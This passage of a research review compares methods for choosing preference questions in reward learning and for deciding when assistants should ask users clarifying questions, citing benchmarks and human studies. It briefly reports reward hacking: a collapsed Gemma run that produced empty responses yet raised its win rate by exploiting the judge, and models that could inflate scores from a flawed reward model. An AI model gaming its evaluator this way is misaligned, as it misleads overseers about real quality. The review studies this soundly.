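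Asking all the questions at the start works in a bandit because the arms never change. But an agent learning Pong reaches new situations as it improves, and answers about its early play give little information about those situations.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark for comparing such design choices. Its simulated users are less perfect than Christiano and colleagues' program. One follows the Bradley–Terry model, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, call similar clips equal, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

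Lee and colleagues compared several ways to choose questions on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 questions. Choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked better than choosing at random. Choosing pairs that differed as much as possible from one another did no better than random and was slower. They tested these rules on only one task, and warn that the effects of design choices vary between tasks.

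The uncertainty rules did best even though the simulated user judged more of their pairs equal. A tie still gives the reward model information, and a program can declare one without effort. But a person may have to watch two similar clips several times before deciding that they are equally good, so the rule that needed the fewest answers could also have selected the most tiring questions.

Wrong answers often reduced performance sharply, but skipped and tied pairs did little harm and sometimes helped. Asking twice or half as many questions early in training made little difference if the total stayed the same.

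### Choosing between responses from a fixed language model

In experiments with language models, answering a question usually means choosing the better of two responses to a prompt, and researchers call the answer a label. In most of these experiments, another language model or a reward model, called a judge, simulates the user.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested selection on its own by keeping the language model fixed and training only a reward model. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the system chose two to show the judge. The reward model had ten small networks, called heads, which learned from the same labels but started from different random settings. Differences between their predictions indicate what the reward model hasn't yet learned.

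They compared four ways to choose the pair:

- Passive exploration shows two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair for which the heads' predictions of the judge's choice vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes its favourite response, then repeats this until it has a second, different response.

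To measure progress, they used the reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses, and calculated the win rate, which is how often the judge would prefer that response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Because passive exploration shows random pairs, this saving comes from better questions and not from a different way of training the language model.

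Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting questions about responses that were already clearly poor, so the answers reduced uncertainty without changing the final choice. Double Thompson sampling selects only questions about responses that at least one head rates highest.

The test suited double Thompson sampling because the reward model was used only to pick the best of 100 responses. In full training, the reward model also has to guide the language model as its responses change.

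### Ten times fewer labels in online training

Many of the same researchers then applied selection to a language model that learns during the experiment. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Their system works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
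2. Each of 100 reward heads predicts the probability that the judge will choose one response over the other, for every pair.
3. The system selects the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions and sends it to the judge.
4. It uses the judge's choices to update the main reward model, and then each of the 100 heads separately.
5. It updates the language model to make responses with high predicted rewards more likely, and starts the next batch with the updated model.

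If half the heads predict a 90% chance that the judge will choose a given response and the other half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero, even though the judge's answer is just as hard to guess. The rule therefore avoids pairs for which every head predicts 50%, much as information gain does.

In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", so the model would learn nothing about the comment from a choice between them. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

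With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched the win rate of a standard system trained on 200,000. But the standard system also trained offline, meaning it collected all its labels on responses from the original language model before it began to improve that model. The tenfold saving therefore comes from both online training and better questions.

Asghari and colleagues ran two other versions that help separate these benefits. One trained offline but started again with fresh responses after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. The other trained online but showed the judge two randomly chosen responses out of the 16. Both did much better than ordinary offline training.

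The online version with random pairs is the right control for selection because it differs from the full system mainly in how it chooses pairs and in the extra heads needed to measure variance. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and selection each bring enormous gains, but they give a number only for the combined gain.

With earlier online training methods, the language model improved for a while and then became much worse. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to the model's training signal. The offline system didn't use it.

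### The thousandfold figure

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their system could match a billion offline labels with one million, a saving of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate after *n* labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each system. The larger *b* is, the faster the win rate approaches 100%.

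If both curves are right, the saving keeps growing as the number of labels increases. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, *b* has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new system as for the offline one. If *b* were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times.

A billion labels is also 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the offline comparison. The fitted curve assumes that both systems' win rates would eventually approach 100% rather than level off lower. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. Asghari and colleagues train much more of their reward model, so a plateau might come later.

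### Random pairs that are hard to beat

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the model before this training. In the online version, the current model writes the responses to be compared.

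The selection method has two stages. It first picks the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning the model is least sure what to write. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made a response.

Oh and colleagues compared this method with random pairs in 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs for each method. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27. The table gives five examples, with the win rate against the model before DPO and the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability.

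| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, selected pairs | Change in accuracy, random pairs | Change in accuracy, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
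| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

Selection helped most with Gemma. Some runs with random pairs collapsed and the model lost much of its general ability, while runs with selected pairs stayed stable. This difference was much smaller for the more capable small models.

Collapse also showed that win rates can rise while responses get worse. In one Gemma run, the responses shrank until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet the win rate rose above 70% because the model had learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. Asghari and colleagues used one judge both to train their models and to calculate win rates, so they could have missed a milder version of this problem. However, their judge was much stronger, and they show an example in which the model trained on selected questions solves a mathematics problem that the offline model gets wrong.

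Selection was also slow, taking 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. Oh and colleagues conclude that such a small and occasional benefit is hard to justify when it takes about 20 times as much computing time.

### Why the two results differ

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Online training with selected pairs against offline training with random pairs | Selected against random pairs, both in online training |
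| Selection rule | Greatest disagreement about the judge's choice | Prompts with high entropy, then the largest difference in implicit reward |
| Reward model | Separate, with 100 extra heads | None for selection |
| Size of language model | 9 billion parameters | About 2 to 7 billion |
| Judge | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 |
| Training prompts | 200,000 | 10,000 per task |

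The main figures are compatible, because online training could account for most of the tenfold saving, and random pairs would then be nearly as good as selected ones. But Asghari and colleagues also found a large gain over random pairs within online training, which conflicts with Oh and colleagues' result.

The selection rule is the most likely explanation. A large difference in implicit reward means the model already predicts with confidence which response the judge will prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 3 gives a 95% probability that the judge prefers the higher-reward response, so if that probability is accurate, asking yields less than 0.3 bits. Asghari and colleagues' rule instead selects pairs on which plausible reward models disagree.

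Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found the same weakness in the rule that Oh and colleagues adapted. It did well with a Gemma model but worse than random selection with Llama-2. They suggest that large differences are useful at first because the model is often confidently wrong, and the labels correct it. As the model improves, more of its confident predictions are right, so the rule picks questions the model can already answer.

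The lack of a separate reward model in Oh and colleagues' experiments probably also matters. Their language model provides a single estimate of each reward, without a range of alternatives to show where it is unreliable. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that Boltzmann exploration, their best method without uncertainty estimates, did much worse than double Thompson sampling, which uses them. A reward model can also score responses that nobody has labelled. Asghari and colleagues use one to train the language model on another 64 prompts after each labelled batch, so a more informative label can improve more than one response.

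Oh and colleagues also select prompts, while Asghari and colleagues ask about every prompt and choose only the responses. If the prompts with the highest entropy are unusual, concentrating on them could give the model less training on ordinary requests. Neither study isolates this effect.

Model size doesn't explain the conflicting results well. Oh and colleagues suspect that selection helps capable models less, because these models have already learned most of what they need and almost any pair of their responses is useful. But Asghari and colleagues found a large benefit with a bigger model. Differences between the judges don't explain the conflict well either, since the selected pairs also did worse than random ones under all three GPT-5 judges on the instruction task.

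### Better rules within preference optimization

If the selection rule is the problem, a better rule should beat random selection even with DPO. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that estimates how each possible label would change the language model. It favours labels whose effects would differ most from those of the labels already collected. In each round, their system chose 50 pairs from 3,000 candidates.

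Across three models and two tasks, summarizing posts and answering questions at length, Lin and colleagues' method got a higher average reward than random selection and two earlier active methods. But by the final round of one comparison, the methods scored nearly the same. They expect selection to matter less with larger models and very noisy labels. The same reward model provided the labels and scored the results, so the trained models could have raised their scores by exploiting its flaws.

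*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) combines DPO with the kind of ensemble that Oh and colleagues left out. A language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in the ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are widely split, the judge compares two of the responses. If they mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label itself. These artificial labels are used to train the language model but never the ensemble, because that would train the ensemble on its own mistakes.

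The table compares AERO with ordinary online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble but doesn't select which prompts go to the judge. The percentages are win rates, adjusted for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test with a different judge.

| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64,000 labels, 12.9% | 45,300 labels, 14.2% | 31,500 labels, 15.3% |
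| Llama-3-8B | 38,400 labels, 40.5% | 27,300 labels, 44.4% | 18,300 labels, 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64,000 labels, 8.8% | 45,300 labels, 11.5% | 27,300 labels, 11.7% |

AERO used at most about half as many labels as online DPO and scored higher on all three models. Its main advantage over SEA was that it used fewer labels, since their scores were almost the same on both Llama models. The result for the 8-billion-parameter model comes from a single run.

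Singhal and colleagues also compared their rule for choosing prompts with a control that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random, with nothing else changed. On Llama-3.2-1B, AERO had a higher average win rate than the control at every number of labels. Sending extra prompts to the judge whenever the ensemble's own label was doubtful used more labels without improving the result.

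AERO's saving is close to that of Ji and colleagues' method, the practical version of which matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

### What label counts leave out

In these language model experiments, people never labeled the pairs that the systems selected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that simulated answers are so common in this research because real feedback needs a suitable interface, arrives after a delay and varies in reliability.

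The choice of judge can also favour some methods. Singhal and colleagues' judge always picks the response it scores higher, even when the scores are close. Their system avoids comparisons that its ensemble predicts are close to 50–50, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. The filter might matter more with people, whose answers to close comparisons are less consistent. Asghari and colleagues' judge makes random errors, but it follows the Bradley–Terry model, which their system also assumes and which people follow only roughly.

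Christiano and colleagues compared simulated answers with real ones. On the robotics tasks, a person's answer was usually between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On most of the Atari games, real answers did about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often only matched 40% fewer simulated answers. Real answers did better in one robotics task, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The comparison shows that simulations can underestimate how many answers a system needs, but it does not show whether selection saves as many questions when people answer.

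Online training also requires people to answer at particular times. Asghari and colleagues' system updates after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take more than 300 rounds. A simulated judge answers immediately, but people would have to be available throughout training, the on-call burden that Krueger and colleagues describe. In Christiano and colleagues' work, the agent's progress became irregular when one contractor departed from the usual schedule. With offline training, people can answer whenever it suits them.

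Labels selected for one model may also be less useful for the next. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of a Gemma model on different examples, then gave each the same three sets of preference labels. The set that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. If a developer has to collect new labels for each model, selection may save less than it appears to.

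Selecting questions takes computing, which can cost more than the labels it saves. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 for 5,000 labels, at the US minimum wage. A selection method that halved the labels but doubled the computing would have saved $18 and added $25, raising the total from $61 to $68. Lin and colleagues argue that skilled labelling now usually costs far more than the computing needed to select questions. That makes selection easier to justify, provided that it does reduce the number of labels needed.

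Asking for fewer labels may not save people time, because each label can take longer. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. A designer who counted only comparisons would therefore choose long clips, even if people spent more time watching them. Viewing time rose roughly in proportion to clip length, except for very short clips, where people needed a while to understand what was happening. The researchers used the shortest clips for which viewing time was still proportional to length.

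Selection rules for language models may favour longer text in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the prompts and responses on which judges disagree may be longer than average. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, a question about a 1933 order on gold, the two responses with the lowest variance total about 60 words, and the two with the highest variance total about 250. They chose the example to show an extreme case, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

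Total labeling time is the number of labels multiplied by the time each one takes. If selected pairs took twice as long to judge as random ones, a method that halved the number of labels would save no time, but one that cut it tenfold would save 80%.

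## Experiments with simulated users: when assistants should ask

Training a reward model can take thousands of answers, often from paid workers, but a language-model assistant asks the person it is helping, who may lose patience after three or four questions. Several research groups have tested whether such assistants can tell when another question is worth the user's time. In most of these tests, a second language model plays the user.

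### Subtracting a price from each question

Dong and colleagues apply the value-of-information calculation to an ordinary language model, without any extra training. In each turn, the assistant goes through these steps:

1. It gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few yes/no or multiple-choice questions.
3. It predicts how a user with each possible wish would answer each question.
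4. It adds each possible answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.

The assistant uses these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, and asks the best question only if its value exceeds the query cost *c*. The questions have to be closed because the third step needs a short list of possible answers.

The researchers tried the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

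- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, for a reward of 1
- diagnosing which of 15 diseases a patient has, for a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, given five earlier choices
- buying a product online when the request leaves out details such as size or colour

They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and kept the best. By their count, the new method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives the results for Gemini on the animal and diagnosis tasks combined.

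| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative depends on the cost of asking, so a designer would have to retune it whenever that cost changed. The value-of-information method needs only the cost. But it did worse at the two highest costs, and at 0.20 it would have done better by never asking. An assistant with accurate probabilities asks only when it gains on average, so this loss suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

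In some of the cases counted as matches, the method scored slightly lower. With GPT-4.1 on the shopping task, at a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52 and never asking scored 0.54.

In one pair of conversations, the number of questions depended on the stakes. At a cost of 0.05, the value-of-information method asked eight questions about an animal and correctly guessed "alpaca" with only 55% confidence. An assistant with a 90% confidence threshold would have asked 17 questions and given the same answer. In the diagnosis task, that assistant would have stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information method asked 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

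### When the user can correct the assistant

Dong and colleagues' conversations end once the assistant acts. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, an assistant that also allows for corrections after it acts (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*). They treat the conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intent is hidden.

REVOIR first writes several descriptions of what the user might mean. It rates each description from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the conversation so far, then divides each score by the total to get weights. Two descriptions with scores of 9 and 6 would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

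To estimate the value of acting, REVOIR drafts an answer and scores it from 0 to 1 under each description. The expected reward *R* is the weighted average of these scores, minus any penalty for making the user read the answer.

To estimate the value of asking, REVOIR writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user who fits each description, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. It then subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, which depends on their length. It asks the best question if asking has a higher value than acting.

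If the user can correct a wrong answer, acting also provides information. REVOIR estimates the value of acting as

$$V_{\text{act}} = R + (1 - w_{\max}) \sum_{n} w_n \left(R_n - C_n\right)$$

Here *w*<sub>*n*</sub> is the weight of description *n* and *w*<sub>max</sub> is the largest weight. *R*<sub>*n*</sub> is the expected reward after a correction from a user who meant *n*, and *C*<sub>*n*</sub> is the cost of that correction. The factor 1 − *w*<sub>max</sub> stands for the chance that the user will need to correct the answer.

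Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. REVOIR gives a weight of 0.6 to the 1947 film and 0.4 to the 1994 remake. An answer about the right film is worth 0.9, an answer about the wrong one is worth 0, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.1.

If the first answer is final, answering immediately is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct the answer, answering immediately is worth 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86, so REVOIR does that instead. This is better than asking because the user has to make a correction only 40% of the time, whereas asking always subtracts 0.1.

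The estimate of how often the user will make a correction depends only on the weights, not on the answer. An answer that names the actors in both films would need no correction, but REVOIR would still add 0.32 for a correction. This shortcut can therefore make acting without asking look better than it is.

### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and a reference answer for each. GPT-4o-mini played a user who had one meaning in mind and also scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the task the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct the assistant up to five times.

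They compared REVOIR with three other kinds of assistant:

- REIGN works like REVOIR but values questions by information gain.
- Entropy thresholding asks until the weights are concentrated enough on a few descriptions.
- ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to write out its reasoning before each action, with no explicit weights or costs.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR and REIGN appear at two word budgets, which set how long a message can be before it incurs a penalty. "Clarifications" are questions plus corrections.

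| Method | Questions, first answer final | Correctness | Clarifications, user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, larger budget | 5.2 | 0.550 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| REIGN, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, larger budget | 8.2 | 0.529 | 9.3 | 0.556 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

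At the larger budget, REIGN asked three more questions than REVOIR without giving better answers. It kept asking as long as the replies reduced its uncertainty about what the user meant, even if they would not have changed its answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and entropy thresholding came close to REVOIR's correctness but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

When users could also make corrections, REVOIR's total number of clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, fell at six of the seven budgets tested. At the smallest budget, the total rose slightly, although REVOIR asked half as many questions as before. The totals for all the other methods rose. The count treats a correction and a question as equal, but a user who makes a correction has also had to read a wrong answer.

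The differences in correctness are small. Llama scored 0.495 when it answered without asking anything, and only 0.619 when it saw the right answer and put it in its own words. When the first answer was final, ReAct did about as well as REVOIR with a similar number of questions. An assistant that generated 20 ReAct responses and selected among them scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR at any budget, but it processed over three times as much text as any version of REVOIR. REVOIR's main benefit here was getting similarly correct answers with fewer interruptions.

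### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five settings for how much the model reasons before it responds. Above "low", it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer without considering whether they have understood the question.

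An assistant that asks less can still do well, because it can cover several meanings in one answer. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got the question about Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. With some reasoning enabled, its direct answers scored higher than those of every assistant that asked questions. The scoring rules didn't penalize length, so the scores didn't reflect the time a user would spend reading about the other versions.

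When a user asks about a film, the assistant can avoid asking a question back by giving four names instead of one, which take a few seconds to read. This doesn't work when the assistant has to act, because it can't cook an omelette in both butter and olive oil to avoid asking which the user prefers.

### Cooking breakfast for someone with hidden preferences

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which an assistant makes breakfast in a kitchen described in text. There are eight tasks, such as preparing an omelette, and 16 simulated users with about 14 preferences each. A user might want non-dairy milk, or drinks before food. On average, five or six of a user's preferences apply to a given task. A language model that knows the user's preferences answers the assistant's questions, and a program checks which preferences the assistant has followed. If the assistant doesn't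 finish part of a task, such as making the tea, every preference about the tea counts as violated.

Patel and colleagues also trained an assistant with Reflection-DPO, which uses a "teacher" model and a "student" model. Only the teacher is given the user's preferences. When the teacher would act differently from the student, the student writes a question that might have helped it choose the teacher's action. For example, if the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the student might ask about toppings. The researchers keep the question if it makes the student sufficiently more likely to predict the teacher's action. They then use direct preference optimization to train the student to prefer the useful question, or in other cases the teacher's action, to what it originally did.

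A student trained only to copy the teacher's actions satisfied 16.5% of new users' preferences, compared with 28.6% for an untrained model that never asked anything. The teacher already knew what the user wanted, so its actions included no questions for the student to learn from.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later ran REVOIR on the same test with the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives results for simulated users whose preferences the assistants had not seen.

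| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE (trained) | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Untrained model | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Teacher, which sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

With new users, REVOIR satisfied 13 percentage points more preferences than Reflection-DPO while asking about a fifth as many questions. With users seen before, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and Reflection-DPO satisfied 44.1%, but this comparison is less fair because REVOIR's prompt included those users' true preferences.

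REVOIR's lead can't come from asking more questions, since the untrained model asked about as many and satisfied far fewer preferences. REVOIR's results also depended heavily on how it represented its beliefs. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference, while another weighs complete lists of preferences against one another. Without examples, this second version also asked roughly two questions but satisfied only 33% to 36% of new users' preferences.

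The assistant that asked before every action wasted many of its 22 questions on facts it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Reflection-DPO asked more questions than it needed to because, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, its training did not penalize asking.

REVOIR did have a query cost, but it was so low that a question was worthwhile if it raised satisfaction by 0.05 percentage points. So the cost doesn't explain why REVOIR stopped after about two questions when five or six preferences applied. It looks only one question ahead, so it may have stopped too early. It also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask as they went.

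### Training a model to ask

REVOIR and the method from Dong and colleagues call a language model many times before each reply. Other methods do most of this work earlier, in training. STaR-GATE, which Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on the simulated conversations that make an ideal final response most likely. CollabLLM, from Shirley Wu and colleagues in 2025, simulates how a conversation would continue and rewards responses that lead to task success, efficient interaction and engagement, so its reward takes some account of the user's effort.

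The comparisons above may understate how well trained models perform. Patel and colleagues adapted STaR-GATE to their kitchen task by training on the most successful third of the model's own attempts. Since the untrained model asked few questions, those attempts probably contained few good examples of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted Reflection-DPO to CondAmbigQA, where it asked two to three questions and still scored lower than the same model answering directly. In both cases, the researchers who adapted the method had a competing one of their own.

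In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) got much larger gains from training. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a request for an image. The assistant could ask a simulated user about what was missing, and its reward was the share of removed details it recovered. When it could ask one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. Without questions, the assistant recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

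The reward didn't include a penalty for asking questions. When the trained and untrained models asked the same number of questions, the trained model's were each 22 to 37 words longer, and the replies were 7 to 10 words longer. A fixed penalty per question would also give an assistant a reason to put more into each one.

The trained model also usually asked too few questions when it could choose how many to ask, and it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. In training, the number of questions was always set in advance, so the model learned what to ask but had no practice deciding when to stop.

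### A limit on questions instead of a price

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-player version of Battleship in which the assistant has a fixed allowance of questions. A "captain" fires at hidden ships on an eight-by-eight grid, and a "spotter" who can see the ships answers yes/no questions. The captain can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. Questions don't use up shots, so there is no penalty for asking until the allowance runs out.

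The researchers gave language models three kinds of help. One picked the question with the highest information gain from several candidates. Another used all the answers so far to find the square most likely to contain a ship. A third decided between asking and shooting, and chose to ask if

$$0.95 \times p_{\text{after}} > p_{\text{now}}$$

Here *p*<sub>now</sub> is the chance that the best available shot will hit, and *p*<sub>after</sub> is the expected chance after an answer. If the best shot has a 40% chance, the captain asks only if it expects the answer to raise that chance above about 42%. The factor of 0.95 acts as a small penalty on asking that grows with the chance of a hit.

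Grand and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 to 1, penalizing both wasted shots and missed ships. Choosing questions by information gain almost eliminated Llama-4-Scout's redundant questions, which had made up 18.5% of the total. But this alone raised the accuracy of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03, because these models were poor at turning answers into shots. With all three kinds of help, Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and it beat GPT-5 in two-thirds of matched games at about 1% of the cost.

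Stronger players also asked fewer questions. GPT-5 and the 42 people in the study asked about eight per game, while the unaided weaker models used nearly all of the 15 they were allowed, mostly at the start. But among the people, pairs that asked more tended to score higher. So asking was useful, but the weaker models used up their questions before they knew what they would need to find out later.

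This game and the breakfast test separate how good a question is from how well an assistant uses the answer, and the value of information depends on both. An assistant that overestimates how well it will use an answer will ask questions that aren't worth the user's time.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

A simulated user has a known intent, so researchers can check whether the assistant found it. They can also repeat a conversation, changing only the penalty for asking or the assistant. Simulations are therefore a good way to test whether an assistant responds sensibly to the penalty it has been given.

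To check whether the simulated user behaves realistically, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read conversations from the CondAmbigQA test and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The participants agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers it had accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it had rejected.

Several of those 10 answers sounded satisfactory but didn't match what the simulated user was supposed to mean. A real user might have accepted such an answer without noticing the mistake. REVOIR answers sooner when it predicts that the user will correct mistakes, so it would ask too few questions if users missed them.

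In one experiment with less cooperative users, the simulated user had a 20% chance of replying to a clarifying question with something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when its first answer was final, although its planning didn't account for such replies. This shows that it can cope with unhelpful answers, but the chance of getting one didn't rise as the user was asked more questions.

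Pranav M R and colleagues programmed their simulated user to run out of patience. If the assistant may ask up to *B* questions, the chance that the user stops after at most *b* answers is

$$P(\text{stops by } b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With a limit of ten questions, 35% of simulated users would stop by the fifth answer. This figure depends on an exponent of 1.5, which the researchers chose by judgment. The stopping point is random and doesn't depend on how long or useful a question is, so an assistant can't learn from these users which questions annoy people.

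Training with the impatient user didn't help even when the assistant was tested with impatient users. With a set number of questions, it recovered 66% of the missing details, while the assistant trained with patient users recovered 69%. In a later test with people, participants chose to answer fewer questions from the trained assistant than from the untrained one. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, which a randomly chosen stopping point can't reproduce.

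## What studies with people have measured

A simulated user's patience is set by its programmer, so researchers have to question real people to learn how much of a burden questions are. They can time the answers and ask people to rate their effort or irritation, but these two measures often give conflicting results. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and argue that reinforcement learning systems that use human feedback often disregard such human factors.

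### Constant questions or questions on request

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon simple concepts, such as "house", a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. The teacher laid two paper shapes on a table and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking whether they did. Simon asked questions by requesting that the teacher swap one of the shapes for another and label the new pair.

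Each person taught four versions of Simon:

- one that never asked anything
- one that asked after every example the teacher labelled
- one that asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing
- one that asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

Only 6 of the 24 people taught Simon the exact concept when it never asked questions. It learned more accurately and from fewer examples in the three versions where it did ask, and those versions did not differ significantly from one another.

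However, the questions didn't make the sessions significantly shorter, because people couldn't tell when Simon had finished learning and carried on teaching it. Counting only the examples Simon needed would therefore overstate how much time the questions saved the teachers.

People disagreed about constant questions. One teacher found them "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others complained that Simon bombarded them or left them with a minor role. At the end, everyone chose between the last two versions on the list. Sixteen of the 24 people preferred to decide for themselves when Simon could ask. The other eight preferred to leave it to Simon, because this took less effort and felt more balanced. If people had no preference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The choice left out the version with constant questions, so it doesn't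 show how many people would prefer questions on request to constant questions.

People answered a larger share of the questions when Simon asked constantly than in the other two versions, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to ignore more. One likely reason is that Simon could change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a useless question before it could ask a useful one. This happened more often in the versions that asked less, and many teachers noticed and declined to answer. The researchers also suggest that teachers who had been in charge from the start were reluctant to give up control. A high response rate therefore doesn't show that people are happy with the number of questions.

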